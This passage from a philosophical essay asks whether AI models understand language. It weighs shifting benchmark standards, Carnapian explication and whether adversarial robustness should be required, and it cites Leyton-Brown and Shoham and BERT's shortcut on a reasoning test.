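Nearly everyone who now chooses among these concepts has already seen how the models perform. Goldstein and Stanovsky describe a pattern going back about 70 years, in which researchers adopt a task as a test of understanding, machines master it, and researchers move on to a harder one. Chess was such a test for nearly 50 years, and then Go replaced it. In a well-known language test, a system judges whether one sentence follows from another. Its designers called this skill fundamental to understanding language, but researchers tested far fewer models on the test once the scores levelled off.

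Requiring robustness now can look like the same move, because models have passed the exams and proved the theorems, and critics have found something else for them to fail. Any imperfect system will fail some test if people look hard enough, so critics could keep adding requirements forever. No one demands that a mathematician withstand millions of attempts to confuse her before agreeing that she understands mathematics.

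Defenders of the models change the standard too if they predicted that robustness would come with understanding and then, after seeing robustness lag, decide that only typical performance ever mattered.

The other answer is that the tests were only ever stand-ins for understanding. When BERT turned out to be passing a reasoning test by spotting words like "not", it made sense to drop the test. *Explicating objectual understanding* argues that an account of understanding should be an explication, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact and useful one. Biologists did this when they stopped counting whales as fish, and the change was legitimate because it reflected what they had learned about whales.

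Leyton-Brown and Shoham also let examiners add an answer to the list of ridiculous answers after a system has given it. Nobody could write the whole list in advance, and if someone did, developers might train their systems to avoid just those answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham admit this is hard on developers, but think it is fair to anyone who claims their system understands.

I would not treat all such changes alike.

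Calling an absurd answer ridiculous after the fact doesn't change the standard, because the standard already ruled out ridiculous answers. Adding adversarial inputs to the domain does change it, since the 0.1 percent limit applied to the questions a system normally receives. That change needs its own justification, such as that the system now reads messages from strangers. Requiring the right answer under every harmless change to the input is hardest to justify, because almost nobody would accept it as a test for people.

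Choosing a definition to fit the data also makes the conclusion circular. If critics adopt the strictest standard because they know that attacks succeed, "these models do not understand" only repeats that attacks succeed, and the lag of robustness behind capability is no longer evidence for anything further. To make it evidence again, critics would have to specify in advance the type of attack, the effort allowed to the attacker, and the failure rate they would accept from a person under comparable conditions, and then test the next model.
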